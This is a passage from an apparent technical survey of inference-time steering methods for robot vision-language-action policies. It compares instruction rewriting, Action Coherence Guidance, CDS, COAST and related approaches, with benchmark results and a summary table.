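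Rewriting the instruction takes about 4 to 20 seconds before the robot moves and adds no time afterward. Watts and Cui compared it with CoVer, which chooses among 40 combinations of wording and action at every step. CoVer did worse than unmodified π0 on all three sets of instructions they tried. On deliberately complicated instructions, for example, it succeeded 21.6% of the time, compared with 24.5% for π0.

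### Steering away from a worse version of the policy

Action Coherence Guidance changes the denoising, like a guidance field, but gets its push from a damaged copy of the policy. Normally, a mechanism called self-attention lets each action in a chunk take account of the others. The program turns this off in some layers, so each action can attend only to itself. The resulting velocity v_bad produces jerky movements, and the program steers away from it:

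v_guided = v + λ(v − v_bad)

If v is 0.40, v_bad is 0.46 and λ is 3, the guided velocity is 0.22. Where v and v_bad are equal, guidance doesn't change the velocity.

When Park and colleagues damaged three of the eight self-attention layers in GR00T N1, success on RoboCasa rose from 32.6% to 39.3%. In a test where a real arm moved three strawberries, the average share placed rose from 43.6% to 74.4%. Averaging five chunks also made the arm move more smoothly, but raised the strawberry score only to 54.4%, partly because averaging two routes could leave the arm hesitating between strawberries.

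The method requires no training beyond the policy's own, but it uses about 1.5 times the usual computation. It can make a grasp steadier, but a smooth movement can still hit an obstacle such as a cupboard. An engineer could add the method's push to that of an obstacle field, since both act on the velocity.

### Head-to-head tests

Gökmen and colleagues provide the broadest comparison, using π0.5 throughout:

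| Method | 62 difficult LIBERO tasks | LIBERO-PRO, objects moved | RoboLab-120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 5.3% | 26.6% | 26.4% |
| Flow Reversal Steering | 7.2% | 31.6% | 27.2% |
| COAST | 6.5% | 26.1% | 26.4% |
| CDS, one direction | 17.4% | 37.4% | 28.6% |
| CDS, optimized strengths | 20.6% | 45.6% | 33.1% |

COAST's small effect here doesn't necessarily contradict Miao and colleagues' results. COAST needs successful attempts to learn from, and π0.5 rarely succeeded at the difficult tasks. It also received no target position, while CDS and Flow Reversal Steering got exact ones from the simulator. Gökmen and colleagues wrote their own version of COAST, so differences in the code may also have affected the result.

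On the real arm, CDS scored 79%, with half credit for partial completion, and Flow Reversal Steering scored 45%. One of the researchers scored the trials and knew which method was running, which could have favored CDS.

On a smaller set of trials, searching for a better starting noise over 100 optimization steps raised success from 4.6% to 15.6% but took 9.8 seconds per chunk. CDS reached 19.9% in 0.52 seconds. The search does worse because π0.5 turns very different noises into nearly the same chunk, whereas a push late in denoising acts on the chunk almost directly. On average, changing the starting noise by one unit moved each number in the chunk by only about 0.001.

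This supports acting during denoising, but it doesn't show that guidance fields beat CDS. None of the papers on these alternatives uses OmniGuide or VLS as a baseline or measures collisions with furniture. The argument for using a guidance field to avoid obstacles therefore rests on its ability to represent distances.

### When to fine-tune instead

Fine-tuning is the better choice when a robot will repeat the same task many times, or when the policy lacks the skill. Someone has to supply good demonstrations or let the robot practice, but after that the robot can act without extra computation. In the phone-charger test, for example, fine-tuning π0.5 through practice outperformed every steering method.

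Fine-tuning on very small datasets is riskier. When Miao and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on the same 15 attempts per task that COAST used, average success on RoboCasa fell from 40% to 31%, whereas COAST raised it to 55%. GR00T 2's gains from five demonstrations suggest that newer models may need fewer examples.

The two approaches also work together. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned both OpenVLA and the RoboMonkey verifier on LIBERO's long tasks. Adding the verifier raised the fine-tuned policy's success rate from 49.8% to 56.5%.

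### The methods compared

In the table below, "new actions" means chunks that the policy would almost never generate by itself. Everything listed under "training" is in addition to training the policy.

| Method | Access needed | Trained for steering | New actions? | Geometric limits? | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance field (OmniGuide) | Velocity and its gradient | Nothing | Yes | Yes, as a soft penalty | Control rate falls from 30 to 15 Hz |
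| V-GPS | Finished actions | Value function | No | Only if added to the score | Several samples per decision |
| RoboMonkey | Finished actions | Verifier | Only close to the samples | Only if added to the score | About 650 ms per decision |
| Flow Reversal Steering | Velocity | Nothing | Yes, near the reference | Only through the reference | Denoising runs twice, plus VLM calls |
| DSRL | Starting noise | Noise network and critic | Yes, if it finds the noise | Only through the reward | Small when running, but many practice attempts |
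| DemoDiffusion | Partly denoised chunk | Nothing | Yes, near the human movement | Only through the demonstration | Hand tracking |
| COAST | Activations | Filter from 15 attempts per task | Possibly | No | Very little |
| SAFE-Dict | Activations | Concept directions | Not its purpose | No | Concept check on the activations |
| CDS | Activations, plus gradients for the optimized version | 64 directions | Yes | Targets only, so far | 0.34 to 0.52 s per chunk, up from 0.15 s |
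| Instruction rewriting | Instruction | Written rules | Only what new wording brings out | No | About 4 to 20 s, once |
| Action Coherence Guidance | Attention layers and velocity | Nothing | Mostly smoother versions | No | About 1.5 times the usual amount |
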